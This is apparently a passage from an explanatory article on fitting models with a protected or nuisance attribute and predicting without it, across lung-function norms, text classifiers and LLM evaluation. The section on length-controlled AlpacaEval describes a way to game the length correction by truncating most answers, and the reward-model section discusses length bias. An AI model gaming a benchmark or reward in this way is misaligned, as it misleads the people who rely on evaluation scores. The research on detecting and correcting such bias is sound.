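The difference may reflect harm. If pollution or poverty has damaged the lungs of many people in a group, a separate norm for that group includes the damage in what counts as healthy. More accurate measurements of lung volume cannot settle whether this has happened, because nobody can observe what a person's volume would have been under better conditions. Researchers therefore compare the norms with symptoms, scans and survival.

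These comparisons give little support to race-specific norms. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* found that such norms had no advantage in explaining breathlessness or damage visible on chest scans. Bhakta, one of the developers of GLI Global, told UCSF Health that using separate equations based on how people look creates "an illusion of precision". The American Thoracic Society recommended GLI Global in 2023.

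*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) followed patients over time. GLI Global moved 19.2 percent of Black patients from normal to abnormal and 15.0 percent of white patients from abnormal to normal. The volume that the reclassified Black patients could breathe out in the first second fell at a similar rate to that of Black patients whom both equations classed as abnormal, but total volume showed no consistent pattern. The study therefore provides only limited evidence that the new classifications are correct.

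*Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (2026), a study of one safety-net hospital, found larger changes in the interpretation of total lung capacity. After the hospital adopted GLI equations, 34.2 percent of Black patients' tests moved from normal to abnormal, compared with 5.4 percent of white patients' tests. The hospital had previously used a different set of equations altogether, so these figures do not isolate the effect of removing race.

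### Jobs and disability payments

The norms also affect who can do certain jobs and who receives compensation. Harvard Medical School's *New analysis estimates the effects of race-neutral lung function testing* summarises a projection that moving to GLI Global in the United States could change the diagnosis of breathing impairment for 12.5 million people and eligibility for physically demanding jobs such as firefighting for 2.3 million. Findings of impairment without blocked airways would rise by 141 percent among Black people and fall by 69 percent among white people. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans.

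Both sets of equations predicted symptoms, new disease and death about equally well in that analysis. The analysis measured accuracy by how well the results rank patients, which does not show whether a cut-off is in the right place for each group. Jobs and payments depend on cut-offs, so two equations can be equally accurate by this measure and still lead to different decisions for millions of people.

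This change can lower a Black person's rating, which can support a disability claim but disqualify a healthy applicant from the fire service. Mass General Brigham reports that the American Medical Association has revised its guides for rating impairment, which often determine workers' compensation, after doctors argued against using race in them. Those doctors also warn against relying too heavily on cut-offs. Bowerman and colleagues advise considering symptoms and medical history before using GLI Global for decisions about treatment, employment or insurance.

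## The same procedure in text classifiers and reward models

The kidney and lung equations have only a few inputs, and each has a name. A text classifier may have tens of thousands of inputs, one for each word, and a neural network calculates further features that nobody chose. Many of these can reveal who wrote a text or where it came from. Researchers have used fit-full, predict-restricted with these models too, usually to make predictions more reliable rather than fairer.

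### Back-door adjustment for text

Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, predicted from people's tweets whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles. If most of the New Yorkers in the training data are men, an ordinary classifier learns that words men use more often indicate New York. To prevent this, Landeiro and Culotta included each user's gender in training, then averaged the predictions over both genders, weighting each gender by its share of the training data. They call this back-door adjustment, after a formula from causal inference, but they make no causal claim, since the words people use don't cause them to live in either city.

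The data covered 6,000 users, with equal numbers of men and women in each city. Across the training and test sets drawn from these users, the share of men who lived in New York varied from 10 to 90 percent, while the overall shares of men and of New Yorkers stayed constant. The training data could therefore link men to New York while the test data linked them to Los Angeles.

The strongest version of the adjustment was about 20 percentage points more accurate than a logistic regression without gender when the link changed sharply, and at most about 2 points less accurate when the link stayed the same. In training data where 90 percent of New Yorkers were men, the adjustment moved the weights of gendered words almost to zero, while words related to the two cities lost little weight.

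The result depended heavily on the penalty. The data contained about 22,000 different words, far more than there were users, so the words alone could fit the training labels closely. The ridge penalty then largely determines how the model divides the effect between gender and gendered words. In the stronger version, Landeiro and Culotta coded gender as 10 instead of 1. The same effect on the prediction then needs a coefficient one tenth as large, which reduces its squared penalty to a hundredth. Under large shifts, this version was about 15 points more accurate than coding gender as 1. Accuracy levelled off when gender was coded as around 10, so weakening the penalty further would have gained little.

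A simpler option is to discard training examples until the attribute and the label are unrelated. On Twitter data, this worked as well as the stronger adjustment when the link between attribute and label changed sharply. It did about 10 points worse than the other methods at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where the attribute was whether the film was horror. Only 5 percent of the positive reviews were of horror films, so balancing the data meant discarding most of them.

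A third test used speeches in the Canadian parliament to predict whether a member was Liberal or Conservative. The attribute was whether the member's party was in government. In the earlier parliament, every Liberal was in government and every Conservative in opposition, so differences in their language could have come from either party or being in government. The researchers gradually added members from a later parliament, in which the Conservatives governed. With five of these members, discarding data worked best, but with 58, the adjustment worked better than discarding data.

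The later *Robust Text Classification Under Confounding Shift* extended the tests to six data sets, some with several confounders. In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017), Landeiro and Culotta found that the standard adjustment is ineffective when the attribute has to be predicted, because the predicted labels contain errors. To correct for this, they estimate how strongly the true attribute is related to the outcome, then change the predicted labels to match that estimate.

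### Clinical notes from different hospitals

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they combine notes from several hospitals. If drug abuse is more common in one hospital's notes, a classifier can learn to recognise that hospital's abbreviations instead of descriptions of drug abuse. Ding and colleagues, in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations Under Provenance-Related Distribution Shifts*, studied classifiers that use embeddings, lists of numbers a neural network produces to represent a text or image. These classifiers performed fairly well when the link between source and outcome changed, and a back-door adjustment improved them considerably.

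The results were worse when researchers retrained the entire network. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did this with BERT, a 2018 language model. In their training data, the outcome was about four times as common in one group as in the other, and they reversed the ratio in the test data. The table shows each classifier's accuracy, in percent, for the group on which it was least accurate.

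| Prediction | Attribute | Ordinary training | Back-door adjustment | Discarding data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse, from clinical notes | Hospital | 83 | 52 | 87 |
| Death in hospital, from clinical notes | Patient's sex | 28 | 39 | 51 |
| Hate speech | Source of the text | 51 | 53 | 61 |
| Hate speech in online comments | Comment mentions Black people | 51 | 38 | 72 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Fiction or not | 36 | 33 | 63 |

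The comparison puts back-door adjustment at a disadvantage, because Tan and colleagues ran it with default settings but tuned the other methods. They left it out of their main comparison on the grounds that it was not designed for networks that are retrained throughout. It probably failed because such a network can learn to recognise the hospital from the text, and then relies little on the separate hospital variable that the prediction step averages out.

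Discarding data did best on all five tasks, but in lending it would be a poor substitute for fit-full, predict-restricted. Reweighting the loan data to make default equally common in groups A and B, which has the same effect as discarding borrowers, gives education a weight of 27 points, compared with 30 within each group. The weight is lower because balancing treats the whole difference in default as spurious, although A's lower education explains part of it. With clinical notes, treating the whole difference between hospitals as spurious is reasonable if it comes only from how researchers selected the notes.

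### Answer length in language-model evaluation

Developers often compare language models by having another model judge their answers. These judges tend to rate longer answers higher, so a developer can raise a model's score by making it wordier. Length is a nuisance feature, not a protected attribute. Its influence on the scores doesn't wrong anyone, but it makes them less informative.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected a benchmark that compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. The uncorrected score is the win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. To correct it, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

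P(model m beats baseline b) = logistic[θₘ − θ_b + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

The θ terms measure the general quality of each model. The coefficient φ, estimated separately for each model, measures the effect of length. The last term allows for the difficulty γₓ of instruction x, which can affect the two models differently. Because tanh flattens out, each further increase in length matters less.

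To predict, they set the length difference to zero, which removes the second term, and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline but always writes answers one standard deviation longer, and φ is 1. The judge prefers its answers 68 percent of the time, but the length-controlled win rate is 50 percent.

Zero is a natural reference value here, because a model compared with itself should win half the time. Race and sex have no such reference value. But if a model's answers were always longer by the same amount, as in this example, φ would be impossible to estimate, because length would duplicate the model's identity. The regression relies on length differences that vary from one instruction to the next.

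### How well length control works

Dubois and colleagues compared the benchmark's ranking of 38 models with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. Length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement has a p-value of 0.07, so chance could explain it. People may also favour long answers, in which case a ranking could match their votes without measuring quality. In August 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced its own style control, which adds terms for length and formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists, to the regression behind its ranking.

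The clearest benefit is that scores became harder to manipulate. The researchers asked each model to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The raw win rate of one version of GPT-4 ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. Claude 2.1's length-controlled win rate still ranged from 18.2 to 30.3 percent. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) similarly reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23 and 29 percent depending on the requested length.

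Some of this remaining variation may be justified, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. The regression uses only the answer's length, so it cannot separate padding from helpful detail, and it removes the average benefit of both.

The correction also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut every answer to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the altered set scored 3.7 percent without length control and 25.9 percent with it. Adding a weak penalty on φ reduced the length-controlled score to 12.2 percent.

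In lending, penalising the protected attribute's coefficient is a mistake because it brings back the proxy effect. Here the penalty is deliberate, because it attributes more of a model's losses to its quality when the data cannot separate bad answers from short ones. The researchers found that the penalty made no noticeable difference to the scores of models that had not been set up to cheat.

### Two-headed reward models

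Length matters more during training. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores, the language model learns to write them.

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a reward model with two outputs, or heads, on a shared neural network. One head is meant to measure quality and the other length. During training, the sum of their scores had to predict which answer people preferred. The researchers then discarded the length head and trained the language model on the quality score alone.

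This resembles dropping the attribute's term from a full model, except that there is no overlap, because an answer's text fully determines its length. The length can't change unless the text does.

As a result, people's choices cannot show how to divide the score between the heads. If q is the quality score and l the length score, then for any function h of the answer

(q + h) + (l − h) = q + l

Both versions predict people's choices equally well, but discarding the second head leaves q in one and q + h in the other. If h increases with length, q + h still rewards long answers.

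Chen and colleagues therefore added two penalties. The first is

|correlation of q with length| − correlation of l with length

which pushes the quality score towards no correlation with length and the length score towards a perfect one. The second pushes the two heads to use unrelated directions in the network's features.

The first penalty removes more of the association with length than fitting with length and predicting without it would. If better answers tend to be longer because they are more complete, a quality score should correlate with length, just as loan predictions made without the protected attribute still differ between groups. Forcing the correlation to zero is closer to treating every feature of the answer as suspect.

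The penalties removed almost all of the correlation between score and length, and accuracy in predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. But the quality head still favours long answers when it compares two answers to the same question:

| Share of pairs judged correctly | Ordinary reward model | Quality head |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
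| People preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

People preferred the longer answer in 66 percent of the test pairs. Assuming no pair had two answers of equal length, the ordinary reward model scores the longer one higher in about 78 percent of pairs, and the quality head does so in about 73 percent. The quality head still favors the longer answer more often than people do.

This is possible because the penalty applies to the correlation across answers to many questions. Suppose the quality head gives lower scores to all answers when the question needs a long one, but scores the longer of any two answers to the same question higher. These two effects can cancel out in the overall correlation, while the preference for longer answers still affects every comparison between answers to the same question.

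With GPT-4 as the judge, the language models trained on the quality head nevertheless beat models trained on an ordinary reward model at the same average length, for answers of 210 tokens (words or parts of words) or more. Eight students who compared answers from models of similar average length also preferred those from the quality-head models at all three lengths tested. All these experiments used one small language model, Vicuna-7B, and the researchers did not test whether the method works for features other than length.

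### Attributes hidden in embeddings

An insurer that uses embeddings of claim notes or photographs has the same difficulty with protected attributes. In *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, Blier-Wong (2026) gives the example that a photograph taken to assess a damaged roof may also show expensive cars. The wording of a claim note can also reveal someone's language background.

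The more completely an embedding encodes an attribute, the more the method is needed and the harder it is to apply. If an embedding explains 99 percent of the variation in group membership, a linear model fitted without the attribute still includes 99 percent of the direct effect in the gap between its predictions for the two groups. But collinearity makes the standard error of the group coefficient in the full model ten times as large as it would be if the embedding and group membership were uncorrelated, so with a small data set the analyst could not estimate the effect the method is meant to remove.

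The problem is easier to manage if the analyst keeps the network fixed and fits a regression on its embeddings and the attribute. The analyst can then exempt the attribute from any penalty and measure how well the embeddings predict it. If training also changes the network, the network may learn not to rely on the attribute's own term, as BERT probably did.

Some developers instead try to remove the attribute from the embedding, then check whether a second model can still predict it. Blier-Wong warns that the attribute may still be there even if this second model fails, because a different model might predict it. An embedding may also reveal the attribute only when combined with other data. Suppose one feature of the embedding is 1 for members of group A in cities and members of group B in the countryside, and 0 for everyone else. If all four combinations of group and location are equally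 common, neither this feature nor location alone predicts group membership, but together they identify it exactly. The insurer therefore has to test the embedding together with all the other inputs to its pricing model.

A successful prediction does not prove there is a problem either, so Blier-Wong recommends tracing how the inputs change premiums or coverage. Blier-Wong also points out that deleting the whole embedding would not isolate the effect of one attribute, because it would remove many others too. An insurer with no data on the attribute must make further assumptions to estimate its effect.

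Landeiro and Culotta tested a model on data where the link between attribute and outcome differed from the one in the training data. Such a test gives more direct evidence of whether predictions still depend on the original link. Insurers would have to repeat it when they update an embedding model because, according to Blier-Wong, a new version can process claim notes more accurately but also give the pricing model different proxy information.
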